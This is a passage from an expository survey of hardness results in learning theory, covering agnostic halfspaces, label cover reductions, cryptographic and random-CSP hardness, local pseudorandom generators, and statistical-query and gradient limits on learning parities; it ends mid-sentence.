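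Johan Håstad had proved that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee satisfying more than 21/22 as many clauses as the best assignment does. The reduction shrinks this 4.5% gap to 0.7%, because a halfspace can get four labels per clause right whatever the assignment. For example, 1,000 clauses give 7,000 points. Some assignment always satisfies at least three quarters of the clauses, so the best halfspace classifies between 4,750 and 5,000 of those points correctly.

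Nader Bshouty and Lynn Burroughs later lowered the fraction to 84/85. Their result still did not rule out a fast method that always reached 98% of the best agreement.

A sphere centered at the origin can separate these data perfectly, because every − point is at distance 1 from the origin and every + point is at distance √2. Ben-David and colleagues pointed this out and concluded that a poorly chosen model can fit badly and also have a best version that is hard to find. They also showed that it is NP-hard even to estimate how well the best halfspace would do, so comparing model classes by their best fit is hard too.

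### From 99% to 51%

In *New Results for Learning Noisy Parities and Halfspaces*, Feldman, Gopalan and colleagues (2006) widened the hardness gap almost as far as possible. They proved that for every constant ε > 0, it is NP-hard to find a halfspace that correctly classifies a fraction 1/2 + ε of the points, even if some halfspace correctly classifies a fraction 1 − ε.

Suppose ε = 0.01 and some halfspace mislabels only 1,000 of 100,000 points. Finding a halfspace that labels 51,000 correctly is still NP-hard in general, although labeling 50,000 correctly is trivial.

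The sign of a low-degree polynomial can approximate any small circuit of AND and OR gates with a fixed number of layers, and such a sign is a halfspace over products of inputs. Any fast method with a guarantee noticeably above 50% would therefore have given a much faster way to learn those circuits than any known at the time.

Venkatesan Guruswami and Prasad Raghavendra independently proved the same theorem in the same year. Feldman and colleagues used points with rational coordinates, while Guruswami and Raghavendra used points on the Boolean cube, where each coordinate takes one of two values. Rounding the inputs or restricting them to yes-or-no features therefore does not remove the hardness.

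Feldman and colleagues based their proof on linear equations over the rational numbers. They showed that if some assignment satisfies 99% of the equations in a system, it is NP-hard to find one that satisfies even 1%. They got this wide gap by starting from a narrower one and combining equations. Suppose the best assignment satisfies 99.9% of the equations in one system and 90% in another. If we draw 50 equations at random, the best assignment satisfies all of them about 95% of the time in the first system and 0.5% of the time in the second. We can then replace each group of 50 with weighted sums of its equations, because if even one equation fails, nearly all the sums fail too.

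The step from equations to halfspaces works roughly as follows. Each equation becomes two points with opposite labels. Take 2x₁ + 3x₂ = 5 with a tolerance of 0.1. The points are (2, 3, −4.9), labelled +, and (2, 3, −5.1), labelled −. A halfspace through the origin with weights (x₁, x₂, 1) gives them the values

2x₁ + 3x₂ − 4.9 and 2x₁ + 3x₂ − 5.1.

At the solution (1, 1), the values are 0.1 and −0.1, so both labels are right. At (2, 1), which is not a solution, the values are 2.1 and 1.9, so the halfspace labels both points + and gets one right. In general, an equation yields two correct labels if it holds and one if it clearly fails. The halfspace is therefore right on 99.5% of the points if 99% of the equations hold and the rest clearly fail, but on only 50.5% if 1% hold. An equation that narrowly fails can still yield two correct labels, so much of the technical work is ensuring that most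 equations fail by a wide margin when only 1% hold.

### A conjunction that is almost right

In these theorems, some halfspace classifies the data almost perfectly, but it may be complicated, with many different weights. The problem might be easier if a very simple rule, such as a conjunction, is nearly perfect. A conjunction is a single AND, such as "x₁ and x₄ and not x₇". Conjunctions are among the easiest rules to learn when the labels have no errors. A program starts with the AND of every bit and every negation, then deletes each term that some + example contradicts.

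Feldman's *Optimal Hardness Results for Maximizing Agreements with Monomials* (2005) proved that a few errors make learning conjunctions hard if the output must also be a conjunction. That left open whether allowing a richer class of outputs would help, as it did for three-term formulas. Halfspaces were the natural richer class to try because every conjunction is a halfspace. For example, x₁ AND x₂ AND x₃ is x₁ + x₂ + x₃ ≥ 2.5.

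In *Agnostic Learning of Monomials by Halfspaces is Hard* (2010, first presented in 2009), Feldman, Guruswami and colleagues proved that it is NP-hard to find a halfspace that is right on 51% of the points, even if some conjunction is right on 99%. The theorem implies Feldman's result and both 2006 theorems, since it assumes more about the data and accepts any halfspace as an answer. It also covers decision lists, which are chains of rules of the form "if this bit is 1, answer +, otherwise check the next". Every conjunction is a decision list, and every decision list is a halfspace.

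### Label cover and blocks of coordinates

A proof of this kind must start from a gap problem, in which every instance is either almost perfectly solvable or very far from solvable, and it is NP-hard to tell which. An ordinary NP-hard problem is not enough, because the best attempt at an unsolvable instance might violate only one constraint in a million, and the corresponding halfspace would then be almost as accurate as one from a solvable instance.

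The gap problem here is label cover. An instance has a set of vertices and many constraints, each on k vertices. A solution gives each vertex one label from a fixed list. Each constraint has a table for each of its vertices that maps labels to colours. A solution fully satisfies the constraint if all k labels map to the same colour, and weakly satisfies it if at least two of them do. It is NP-hard to distinguish instances in which some solution fully satisfies every constraint from instances in which no solution weakly satisfies more than a tiny fraction of the constraints.

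In the data, each vertex has a block of coordinates, one for each label it could have, so 10 vertices and 4 labels give 40 coordinates. A solution to the label cover instance selects one coordinate in each block, and the corresponding rule outputs + if any selected coordinate is 1. This rule is an OR, and swapping 0 with 1 in the inputs and + with − in the labels turns it into an AND.

Each labelled example comes from a random procedure:

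1. Choose a constraint at random, and toss a coin to decide the label.
2. Put 0 in all the blocks of vertices outside the constraint.
3. Arrange the other k blocks as a grid with one row per vertex, so that labels with the same colour share a column. Fill each column independently, using one recipe for + examples and another for − examples.
4. Replace each bit in these k blocks by a random one with the small probability 1/k².

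In a + example, nearly every column contains exactly one 1, in a random row. In a − example, nearly every column contains only 0s. If a solution fully satisfies the constraint, its k chosen coordinates all lie in one column, so the OR of those coordinates almost always gives the right label.

Feldman and colleagues describe this as a test that draws an example and passes a halfspace if it labels the example correctly. They have to show that a halfspace can pass noticeably more than half the time only if its weights encode a good solution.

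### Matching the moments

With the recipes described so far, a halfspace could pass just by counting 1s, without encoding anything. For example, with k = 4 and 100 columns, a + example would contain 100 ones and a − example none.

We could try to fix this by filling each − column entirely with 1s a quarter of the time, so that both kinds of example contain 100 ones on average. But the intended rule is then wrong on a quarter of the − examples, and the number of ones still helps distinguish the two kinds. It is exactly 100 on every + example and varies on the − examples, so the halfspace "at least 100 ones" is right on all the + examples and on 46% of the − examples, or 73% overall.

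The actual recipes make the exceptions very rare and equalize more than the averages. They use bursts, which are columns where each bit is 1 independently with some small probability. For k = 64 million, the recipes give these numbers per million columns:

| Type of column | + examples | − examples |
|---|---|---|
| exactly one 1 | 999,875 | 0 |
| all 0s | 0 | 999,862 |
| burst, each bit 1 with probability 1/400 | 31 | 56 |
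| burst, probability 2/400 | 31 | 13 |
| burst, probability 3/400 | 31 | 40 |
| burst, probability 4/400 | 31 | 30 |

The unequal numbers in the last column solve four linear equations, so the average of every bit, and of every product of two, three or four bits, is the same for + and − examples. Statisticians call these averages moments. A column contains 51 ones on average for either label, and in the + examples 50 of those come from the bursts. So about one column in 8,000 completely hides the contrast between the others.

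A halfspace adds up weighted bits from all the columns. If no weight dominates, the invariance principle, a generalization of the central limit theorem, implies that the sum's distribution depends almost entirely on the first three moments of the columns. The sums for + and − examples then have almost the same distribution, so the halfspace beats guessing by at most O(1/k).

To do better, a halfspace must put large weights on a few coordinates. For each vertex, the proof lists the labels whose coordinates have large weights. If no two vertices of a constraint have listed labels in the same column, then each column has at most one heavily weighted bit. Fixing the value of that bit uses up one matching moment, which is why the proof starts with four. The remaining bits still match in three moments, so the halfspace still does no better than guessing. Therefore, if a halfspace is right on 51%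 of the examples, a fair share of the constraints must have two vertices whose lists agree on a colour.

We now give each vertex a random label from its list. If each list has at most t labels, this labeling weakly satisfies each such constraint with probability at least 1/t². In an unsolvable instance, no labeling weakly satisfies that many constraints, so no halfspace reaches 51%.

The lists must be chosen carefully, because a variable with a relatively tiny weight can still decide the label. In 10¹⁰⁰x₁ + x₂ − 0.5, for example, x₂ decides the label whenever x₁ is 0. Feldman and colleagues therefore keep removing the largest weight until none of those left dominates the rest. If this takes too many steps, the weights must be shrinking so quickly that setting all but the t largest to zero hardly changes the halfspace's output.

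### The size of the data set

If every table only reorders the labels, this argument gives hardness only under the Unique Games Conjecture, an unproved statement that such label cover problems have a large gap. To assume only P ≠ NP, Feldman and colleagues use tables that map several labels to one colour. This makes the coordinates of those labels nearly identical copies, which a halfspace might exploit. They therefore need instances in which any two labels of a vertex get the same colour in at most a fraction 1/J of the constraints.

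This makes the data set enormous. The proof uses J = 4^(17k) and 7^((J+1)k) labels per vertex, and the burst recipe only works when k is at least about 3 million, because for smaller k one of the required frequencies is negative. J then has about 30 million digits, and the number of coordinates in a single block has more than J digits. Neither number grows with the label cover instance, so the reduction is still polynomial, but no computer could store any of these data sets, unlike the vertex-cover data. The theorem rules out a method that works at every size, but it doesn't give a data set of practical size on which reaching 51% is infeasible.

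### The output must be a halfspace

The theorems apply to every method that returns a halfspace, including the perceptron, support vector machines without a kernel, and boosting over single features. Feldman and colleagues had asked in 2006 whether the sign of a low-degree polynomial might do better, since adding products of inputs to a halfspace often makes hard data easy to classify. Bhattacharyya et al. proved in *Hardness of Learning Noisy Halfspaces Using Polynomial Thresholds* that it does not in general. For any constant degree d, it is NP-hard to distinguish data that some halfspace labels 99% correctly from data that the sign of any degree-d polynomial labels at most 51% correctly.

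In the version of the construction where the tables only reorder labels, a program that has the tables can classify nearly every example correctly, whether or not the label cover instance has a solution. The blocks that are not all 0s reveal which constraint produced an example, so the program can line up the columns and count how many contain a 1. Almost all of them do in a + example and almost none do in a − example. A halfspace cannot do this because it must use the same weights for every constraint.

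### Classes that differ on average

The 1% of errors in these data are placed so that the + and − examples have the same average in every coordinate and the same correlation between every pair of coordinates. If each label were instead flipped independently with some fixed probability below one half, fast algorithms for learning halfspaces would still work.

Ordinary data rarely look like this. Spam and other email differ in how often certain words occur, and patients with and without a disease usually differ in the average of some measurement. If the classes are equally large and a yes-or-no feature is present in 60% of one and 40% of the other, that feature alone gives a halfspace with 60% accuracy. For such data, finding a halfspace with 51% accuracy is easy, and the obstacle in the proof does not arise.

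This does not make the best halfspace easy to find. Suppose 80% of the points are hard data and 20% are easy points, and an extra coordinate is 1 on the easy + points, −1 on the easy − points and 0 on the hard ones. The classes then differ on average. A halfspace that uses only the extra coordinate correctly classifies all the easy points and half the hard ones, or 60% of the mixture, while the best halfspace may be right on more than 99%. But any halfspace that is right on 61% of the mixture is right on at least 51% of the hard points, so finding one is still NP-hard.

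## When the learner may output any program, 1989 to 2021

### Three-term formulas without the format

Every hardness proof so far restricts the learner's output to a halfspace, the sign of a polynomial or a three-node network. The three-term formulas in the colouring reduction are hard to learn only because of this kind of restriction, since an improper learner can output an AND of three-part ORs instead.

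The method relies on a rule of logic. An OR of three ANDs equals the AND of all the ORs that take one item from each of the three. The formula for the four-vertex graph was

(x₂ AND x₃) OR (x₁ AND x₃ AND x₄) OR (x₁ AND x₂ AND x₄),

and taking one item from each bracket gives 2 × 3 × 3 = 18 ORs, such as "x₂ or x₃ or x₁". The AND of all 18 is the same function. Theorists call an AND of ORs with at most three parts each a 3-CNF.

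To learn a three-term formula, the learner starts with the AND of all ORs of up to three bits or negated bits, and deletes each OR that some + example makes false. It never deletes an OR that belongs to the true formula, so its predictor never accepts a point that the true formula rejects. The learner saves time by using far more data. With 100 variables, it starts with about 1.3 million ORs, and the simple bound on sample size gives about 91 million examples for 1% error and 99% confidence, compared with 33,400 if the predictor must be a three-term formula.

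On the colouring data, this learner keeps the OR "xᵢ or xⱼ" for every pair, because each + point has a single 0 and so cannot make the OR false. The − point for the edge between i and j has 0s in exactly those two positions, so the OR rejects it. The learner therefore fits every point for every graph, including graphs with no 3-colouring, and its success does not show whether a colouring exists.

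*From average case complexity to improper learning complexity* explains why the usual proof fails in general for improper learners. An improper learner may fit a data set that no member of the class fits, so its success doesn't tell us whether some member fits the data, which is the NP-hard question. To rule out improper learners, we need labels that no efficient program can predict.

### Why P ≠ NP has not been enough

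An ideal reduction would turn each satisfiable logical formula into data that some small network fits, and each unsatisfiable formula into data whose labels are unpredictable. Nobody has found one, and in 2008 Benny Applebaum, Boaz Barak and David Xiao showed that many standard kinds of reduction cannot do this unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses. The polynomial hierarchy is a sequence of classes of problems built on top of NP, each containing the one before. Most theorists believe these classes are all different, and a collapse would mean that they are all the same from some point on.

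A similar obstacle arises outside learning theory. For labels to be unpredictable, the learner must fail on typical examples, which is a kind of average-case hardness, whereas NP-hardness concerns only the worst case. Andrej Bogdanov and Luca Trevisan proved in 2006 that a large family of reductions cannot derive average-case hardness within NP from NP-hardness, again unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses.

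Their idea is roughly as follows. Suppose a reduction could decide whether any given formula is satisfiable by asking a batch of random questions to a program that answers typical questions correctly. Then someone could convince us that a formula is unsatisfiable by answering the questions in the program's place and attaching a solution to every "yes". If we know in advance what fraction of the answers should be "yes", they cannot falsely answer "no" to many questions without our noticing. Every unsatisfiable formula would then have a short, convincing proof of unsatisfiability. Theorists doubt that such proofs exist, and if they did, the hierarchy would collapse.

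These theorems cover only reductions that choose all their questions in advance and some slightly more flexible ones, so they do not rule out every proof. But as far as anyone knows, P ≠ NP could be true even if every class of small networks had an efficient improper learner. The results below therefore rest on stronger assumptions, either that a cryptosystem is secure or that random instances of some problem are hard.

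### Learning to break a code

Valiant noted in 1984 that cryptography provides functions that no efficient learner can predict, but these needed large, general circuits. Kearns and Valiant (1989), in *Cryptographic Limitations on Learning Boolean Formulae and Finite Automata*, extended this result to much simpler functions.

They started from public-key encryption, in which anyone can encrypt a message with the published key but only the owner of a secret can decrypt it. An eavesdropper can therefore encrypt as many random messages as she likes and label each ciphertext with one bit of its message. This gives her a training set, and the function to be learned is the one that decrypts that bit. A learner that could predict every bit accurately would let her read other people's messages, whether its predictor was a formula, a network or some other program.

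Servedio works this out for the RSA code with exponent 3. The public key is a number N that is the product of two secret primes, and the ciphertext of x is the remainder of x³ after division by N. A toy example has N = 55 = 5 × 11. The messages 2, 3, 4 and 7 become the ciphertexts 8, 27, 9 and 13, and if the label is the last binary digit of the message, the four labels are 0, 1, 0 and 1. To decrypt, the owner raises the ciphertext to the power

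d = (2(p − 1)(q − 1) + 1)/3,

which is 27 for p = 5 and q = 11, and takes the remainder again. The hardness assumption is that when the primes are large and random, no polynomial-time algorithm can find x from its ciphertext without knowing them, even for a small fraction of messages.

Raising a number to a large power takes a long chain of squarings, each of which needs the result of the one before, so this decryption function seems to need a deep circuit. Kearns and Valiant avoided the chain by putting the squares into the input. For the ciphertext 8, the input becomes the remainders of 8, 8², 8⁴, 8⁸ and 8¹⁶, which are

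8, 9, 26, 16, 36.

Since 27 = 16 + 8 + 2 + 1, decryption now only has to multiply 36, 16, 9 and 8. The product is 41,472, which leaves the remainder 2, the original message. The longer input cannot help a learner, because any learner could compute the squares itself. But it makes the target function much simpler, since the secret now only determines which numbers to multiply.

Polynomial-size Boolean formulas can do this multiplication, and so can threshold networks with a fixed number of layers, so neither class has an efficient learner if the code is secure. Boosting turns any learner that does slightly better than guessing on every distribution into an accurate one, so the conclusion also holds for learners that aim for only a small advantage over guessing.

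Each input from the hard distribution is a random number below N followed by its repeated squares, and the label is one bit of the number's cube root modulo N. The earlier proofs used lists of vertices and edges, but this distribution has far too many possible inputs for a lookup table.

Angluin and Kharitonov, in *When Won't Membership Queries Help?*, showed that letting a learner ask for the label of any input it chooses does not help it learn Boolean formulas. Their proof uses encryption schemes that stay secure even when an attacker can have ciphertexts of her choice decrypted.

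### Two layers from lattices

The RSA argument applies to networks with several layers. Klivans and Sherstov (2006), in *Cryptographic Hardness Results for Learning Intersections of Halfspaces*, proved a hardness result for two-layer networks under an assumption about lattices. They showed that for any constant c > 0, no efficient algorithm can learn intersections of nᶜ halfspaces in n dimensions. Such an intersection is a two-layer threshold network whose output unit computes an AND.

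A lattice is the set of all whole-number combinations of some given vectors, like an infinite grid that may be heavily skewed. The problem is to find the shortest nonzero vector in a lattice, given that it is shorter by a factor of about n¹·⁵ than any vector that is not a multiple of it. Oded Regev had designed two public-key codes that are secure if lattice problems like this one are hard, the second through a problem called learning with errors. Any method that breaks such a code for random keys could be used to solve the lattice problem in every case, so the code is secure if the problem is hard even in the worst case. That assumption is more reassuring than one about random instances, but it is not known to follow from P ≠ NP, because lattice problems with such large factors are thought not to be NP-hard.

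Decryption works roughly as follows. The secret is a list of numbers a, and the bit is 0 if a·x is close to a whole number and 1 if it is about halfway between two. So the bit is 1 when

(a·x − k)² > 1/16

for every whole number k in the possible range. If a·x is 3.48, this holds for all k and the bit is 1. If a·x is 3.04, it fails for k = 3 and the bit is 0. Each condition, multiplied out, is a weighted sum of inputs and products of two inputs. Once we add these products to the input, each condition is a halfspace, and the points with bit 1 form the intersection of all of them. Blum and Rivest used the same products to make their data easy to fit, whereas here the products carry the difficulty of breaking the code over to halfspaces.

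The number of conditions may be larger than n, perhaps n³, but we can pad every input with zeros until it has n⁶ coordinates. The number of halfspaces is then the square root of the dimension, and more padding gives any smaller positive power.

According to *Improved Hardness Results for Learning Intersections of Halfspaces* (Tiegel, 2026), nobody knows whether even the intersection of two halfspaces can be learned in polynomial time for every distribution. The paper's own hardness theorem, also based on lattices, covers any number of halfspaces that grows faster than log log n.

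### Samples with coin-toss labels

In *From average case complexity to improper learning complexity*, Amit Daniely, Nati Linial and Shai Shalev-Shwartz developed a second method, which does not use codes. They compared data whose labels come from coin tosses with data that some model in the class fits.

Suppose a learner reads 1,000 examples, each with 100 input bits and a label, and uses 9,000 random bits of its own. Those 110,000 bits determine everything it does, so it can return at most 2¹¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ predictors. Suppose also that the examples come from a data set of a million points, each labeled by a coin toss. A predictor chosen before the tosses has probability at most 2⁻¹²⁵⁰⁰⁰ of being right on at least three quarters of the points. The probability that any of the learner's possible predictors does this well is therefore at most 2⁻¹⁵⁰⁰⁰, so the one it returns will almost certainly be wrong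 on more than a quarter of the data set. A lookup table would not help, since the learner has read only 1,000 of the million points.

But if some model in the class fits all million points, a successful learner that draws its examples from them returns a predictor with a small error on the whole set. So we can tell the two kinds of data apart by running the learner and checking its error. If no efficient program can tell them apart, no efficient learner exists, whatever form its output takes. Daniely, Linial and Shalev-Shwartz call a random data set scattered if any fixed function has only a tiny chance of fitting it well.

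The data set must contain more information than the learner can extract. A polynomial-time learner may use n² examples, or n¹⁰, so the two kinds of data must remain indistinguishable for data sets of size n^a, for every constant a. This condition is demanding, but the task is in one respect easier than designing a code that must resist every attacker, because we can choose a distribution to defeat a learner that is already fixed.

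### Random formulas

To get such data sets, Daniely, Linial and Shalev-Shwartz used random logical formulas. If a formula has 100 variables and 1,000 random clauses with three literals each, a particular assignment satisfies any one clause with probability 7/8, and all of them with probability of about 10⁻⁵⁸. There are only about 10³⁰ assignments, so the formula is almost certainly unsatisfiable. A program refutes random formulas if it can tell them apart from all satisfiable ones. Uriel Feige conjectured in 2002 that no efficient program can do this when the number of clauses is a large fixed multiple of the number of variables.

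More clauses make refutation easier, because a program can ignore the extra ones. For clauses of length K, the best known refutation methods need about n^(K/2) clauses. It is therefore plausible that for every d there is a clause length K such that formulas with n^d clauses are hard to refute. The argument needs an assumption of this kind.

Daniely, Linial and Shalev-Shwartz assumed something much broader, about many kinds of constraint besides clauses. From this they derived that intersections of any number of halfspaces that grows with n, however slowly, are hard to learn. In 2015 the assumption turned out to be false, when Allen, O'Donnell and Witmer, in *How to refute a random CSP*, gave an efficient refutation algorithm. (A CSP is a constraint satisfaction problem, such as 3SAT.)

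*Complexity theoretic limitations on learning DNF's* (Daniely and Shalev-Shwartz, 2014) had already proved a result using only ordinary clauses. The result was weaker because it required the number of halfspaces to grow faster than log n. It also covers DNF formulas, which are ORs of ANDs, if the number of ANDs grows at that rate.

### A nearly perfect halfspace that no program can match

The same method gives a much stronger result for a single halfspace in the agnostic setting. In *Complexity Theoretic Limitations on Learning Halfspaces*, Daniely (2015) proved that for every η > 0 and every c, no efficient learner can guarantee an error of at most 1/2 − 1/n^c, even if OPT is at most η and every input coordinate is 1 or −1. So even when some halfspace is right on 99.9% of the inputs, finding any program that is right on 50.1% is infeasible in general. The 2006 theorems gave nearly the same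 gap assuming only P ≠ NP, but only for learners that had to output a halfspace.

Daniely's assumption concerns random XOR formulas. Each constraint takes K variables with values 1 or −1, some of them negated, and requires their product to be 1. If an assignment satisfies every constraint, Gaussian elimination finds it quickly. If the best assignment satisfies only 99%, elimination fails, and the best known algorithms cannot distinguish the formula from a random one unless it has at least about n^(K/2) constraints on n variables. The proof turns such a formula into labelled data.

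1. Treat each constraint as a data point labelled +. For half of the points, chosen at random, negate the first variable and change the label to −. If the formula was random, the labels are now independent coin tosses. If some assignment satisfied 99% of the constraints, it still predicts 99% of the labels.

2. Write each constraint as K blocks of n coordinates. Block j has 1 or −1 in the position of the constraint's j-th variable, depending on whether it is negated, and 0s elsewhere. The sum of the constraint's K values is then a weighted sum of coordinates, with the hidden assignment as the weights.

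3. Compute the product from the sum. For K = 3, the possible sums are 3, 1, −1 and −3, and the products are 1, −1, 1 and −1. For K = 100, the sum of 100 random values lies between −26 and 26 in about 99.3% of cases. It is always even, so it takes only 27 values in that range, and a polynomial of degree 26 can give the right product for all of them.

4. Add all products of up to 26 coordinates to the input. The polynomial is a weighted sum of these products, so its sign is a halfspace.

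Step 3 matters because the products in step 4 increase the dimension. With degree 26, the new dimension is roughly n²⁶, while the formula can have almost n⁵⁰ constraints before known methods can refute it, so the data set has many more points than dimensions. With degree 100, the dimension would be about n¹⁰⁰ for the same n⁵⁰ points, and a halfspace could usually fit any labels. As K increases, the required degree grows only a little faster than √K, so the data set can be larger than any fixed power of the dimension.

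The reduction must also check that the constraints use the variables about evenly, since otherwise the sums under the hidden assignment might not look random. If this check fails, the formula was not random. To make OPT as small as we like, Daniely replaces single constraints with majority votes among several. An assignment that satisfies 90% of the constraints satisfies a majority of three random ones 97.2% of the time.

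As in the 2009 proof for conjunctions, the data sets are impossibly large. For 100 variables and K = 100, each point would have more than 10⁷⁰ coordinates. The labels are also unlike most natural labels, because changing any one of the 100 hidden values flips the label, and knowing 99 of them does not help predict it.

Daniely used a similar construction to prove the result, without any unproved assumption, for statistical query algorithms, which receive noisy averages over the data rather than individual examples.

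### Local pseudorandom generators

*From Local Pseudorandom Generators to Hardness of Learning* (Daniely and Vardi, 2021) proves that smaller networks are hard to learn, using a different assumption. A pseudorandom generator stretches a short random string of n bits into a longer one that no efficient program can distinguish from a truly random string. It is local if each output bit depends on only k bits of the short string, where k stays fixed as n grows. Oded Goldreich had proposed choosing the k positions for each output bit at random, publishing them, and applying the same function P to the bits in those positions. Daniely and Vardi assume that for every power s, some k and P make this construction a pseudorandom generator that stretches n bits to n^s bits.

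Each output bit gives one labelled example. The input lists the k positions, and the label is the output bit. For each position, the input has a block of n bits that are all 1 except for a 0 in that position. Suppose the secret string is 1001, with k = 2 and P the XOR of two bits. (XOR alone would not be secure, because Gaussian elimination would find the secret.) The positions 2 and 4 hold 0 and 1, so the label is 1, and the input is 1011 followed by 1110. The positions 2 and 3 both hold 0, so the label is 0, and the input is 1011 followed by 1101. If z₁ to z₈ are the input bits, the network

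max(0, z₂ + z₃ + z₅ + z₈ − 3) + max(0, z₁ + z₄ + z₆ + z₇ − 3)

gives the right label for every pair of positions. The first unit outputs 1 when the first secret bit is 1 and the second is 0, and the other unit handles the opposite case. For the positions 2 and 4 the units output 0 and 1, and for the positions 2 and 3 both output 0.

In general, the network needs one ReLU unit for each combination of k bits on which P is 1, so at most 2ᵏ units. We could use a learner for such networks to break the generator by training it on some of the output bits and testing it on the rest. It would predict pseudorandom bits well but be wrong about half the time on truly random ones.

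It follows that two-layer ReLU networks are hard to learn if the number of hidden units grows with n, however slowly. The same holds for intersections of halfspaces, because each AND is false on a halfspace, so the points labelled 0, where all the ANDs are false, form an intersection of halfspaces. This recovers the 2014 result whose assumption had failed.

For networks of a fixed size, Daniely and Vardi need a specific P, the XOR of some of the bits and the majority of the others. They then show that learning two-layer ReLU networks with k hidden units takes time at least about n^(βk) for some constant β, and they derive β = 1/21 from a conjecture by Applebaum and Shachar Lovett. For intersections of k halfspaces, the corresponding β is 1/11. The bound for networks is n¹⁰ with 210 units, which is prohibitive for large n, but only n^(1/7) with three units, which is less than the time needed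 to read a single example. These bounds are therefore too weak to be useful for improper learning of the three-node networks in Blum and Rivest's theorem.

The assumption also implies hardness for simple input distributions. Suppose each of the kn input bits is independently 0 with probability 1/n. Each block of n bits then contains exactly one 0 with probability about 37%, so a constant fraction of inputs are valid lists of positions. The proof replaces each of these with one of the generator's lists and its label, and labels all other inputs 1. The input distribution stays exactly the same, and only the labels depend on the secret. It follows that two-layer networks with n^ε hidden units are hard to learn for any constant ε > 0. Daniely and Vardi get the same result for three-layer networks when the inputs are uniformly random bits or Gaussian.

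### Networks with random weights

All these proofs choose the weights of the target network to encode a secret. An earlier paper, *Hardness of Learning Neural Networks with Natural Weights* (Daniely and Vardi, 2020), instead studies two-layer ReLU networks whose hidden weights are drawn at random, for example from a normal distribution. The networks have about log² n hidden units, and their output is the sum of the units' values, clipped to the range from 0 to 1. An adversary sees the weights and then chooses the input distribution. Assuming that random K-SAT formulas are hard to refute, no efficient learner can, for most draws of the weights, succeed on every distribution the adversary might choose.

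The proof hides a difficult network inside a random one. Suppose a hidden unit has weights (1, −1), and we draw two random numbers, say 0.3 and −1.2. We multiply the weights by these numbers and divide the inputs by them. The new weights are (0.3, 1.2), the new input is (x₁/0.3, −x₂/1.2), and the unit computes

0.3 · (x₁/0.3) + 1.2 · (−x₂/1.2) = x₁ − x₂,

exactly as before. If a random number is as likely to be positive as negative, multiplying it by 1 or −1 does not change its distribution, so the new weights look completely random whatever the old ones were. We can transform the inputs without knowing the old weights, so a learner for random networks would also learn every network with weights of 1 and −1 of this kind. With several hidden units, Daniely and Vardi use a random matrix in place of the separate numbers, so that all the new weights are independent. They start from networks in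 which each unit reads its own block of inputs with the same list of weights, and show that these are already hard to learn.

Therefore, no property shared by at least 90% of random weight matrices is enough to make learning easy for every input distribution. For normally distributed weights with variance 1, the hardness result holds even when input vectors have length at most n^ε, for any small constant ε, whereas a typical vector of n independent standard normal numbers has length about √n.

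This proof depends on the order of the choices. The transformed inputs depend on the same random numbers as the weights, so the input distribution is tailored to one network. The theorem does not cover input distributions that are fixed first, with the weights then drawn independently.

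## Simple inputs with hidden targets: the limits of gradient training, 1993 to 2022

Most of the hard distributions described so far rely on unusual inputs. Another line of work, which began in the 1990s, uses simple inputs, either uniformly random bits or Gaussian vectors, so the difficulty comes entirely from the function that labels them. For such data, theorists could often prove without any unproved assumption that training by gradient descent fails, but the proofs cover only certain kinds of algorithm.

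### Parities

A parity has a hidden subset S of the input bits and outputs 1 if the number of ones in S is odd, and 0 otherwise. If S contains positions 1, 3 and 4, the input 10110 has three ones in S, so its label is 1. Flipping any one of those three bits changes the label, and the other two bits have no effect. With d input bits there are 2ᵈ parities.

If we write 0 as 1 and 1 as −1, for both bits and labels, the parity is the product of the bits in S. When we multiply two different parities, the bits they share cancel because each squares to 1. This leaves a product of one or more random bits, which is equally likely to be 1 or −1. So any two different parities agree on exactly half of all inputs, and their product averages 0, which means they are orthogonal. A guess at S that is wrong about a single bit therefore predicts no better than a coin toss, and we can't tell from its accuracy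 that it was close.

Small networks can compute parities. If s is the number of ones in a subset of three bits, three ReLU units are enough:

max(0, s) − 2·max(0, s − 1) + 2·max(0, s − 2)

equals 0, 1, 0, 1 for s = 0, 1, 2, 3. The difficulty is in finding the weights.

### Learning from averages

In 1993, Michael Kearns introduced statistical query algorithms, which work from noisy averages instead of individual examples. The learner chooses a function q(x, y) with values between −1 and 1 and a tolerance τ, and receives some number within τ of the average of q over the distribution. For example, q(x, y) = y·x₃ gives the correlation between the label and the third bit. A program can answer a query by averaging q over about 1/τ² examples.

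Parities are hard for such a learner, and the proof takes only a few lines. When labels are 1 or −1, any query has the form u(x) + y·v(x), so only the average of y·v(x) depends on the target. Since the parities are orthogonal, the squares of the correlations between v and all 2ᵈ parities add up to at most 1, just as the squared coordinates of a vector add up to its squared length. At most 1/τ² parities can therefore have a correlation above τ. For any other parity, the learner may receive the same answer as if the labels were coin tosses.

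With d = 30 and τ = 0.01, each query rules out at most 10,000 of the 1,073,741,824 parities, so the learner needs more than 100,000 queries. With d = 100, it needs about 10²⁶. These bounds don't depend on P ≠ NP or any other unproved assumption.

### How much the gradient depends on the target

A gradient is a list of averages over the data, so the same reasoning applies to training. *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah, 2017) measured how much the gradient changes when the target changes.

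Let p(x) be the output of any network with weights w, let h be the target, and let g(x) be the list of derivatives of p(x) with respect to the weights. The average squared loss is E[½(p(x) − h(x))²], where E stands for the average over inputs. Its gradient is

E[p(x)g(x)] − E[h(x)g(x)].

The left-hand term is the same for every target. Each entry of the other term is the correlation between h and one derivative gⱼ. If H is a set of orthogonal targets whose average square is at most 1, the squares of these correlations, added up over all the targets in H, come to at most E[gⱼ²]. Dividing by the number of targets, |H|, and adding up over the weights gives

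average over H of |E[h(x)g(x)]|² ≤ G²/|H|,

where G² is the average squared length of g(x). So the gradient is nearly the same vector for almost every target, and the variance around that vector is at most G²/|H|. The bound holds at every setting of the weights and for every architecture, and a similar argument covers the usual classification losses.

For d = 30 there are about 10⁹ parities, so the gradient typically changes by at most G/32,768 when the target changes. Sampling error in a gradient averaged over B examples can be about G/√B, so each step can need about a billion examples to make the error as small as that change. At d = 50 the change is smaller than the rounding error of 32-bit floating-point arithmetic.

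Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues trained a network with one hidden layer of 10d ReLU units, more than enough to represent any parity. Accuracy fell as d grew, and around d = 30 the network stayed at chance level for as long as they trained it. They point out that bad local minima do not cause this failure. The difficulty also depends on the subset S being unknown, since a suitable recurrent network can learn the parity of all the bits. Training data that include intermediate steps can also make such problems much easier.

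### Solving for the subset

None of this makes parities hard to learn. Write the bits as 0 and 1 again, and let vᵢ be 1 if position i is in S. Each example is then a linear equation in which 1 + 1 = 0. With three bits, suppose the examples are 110 with label 1, 011 with label 0 and 001 with label 1. The equations are

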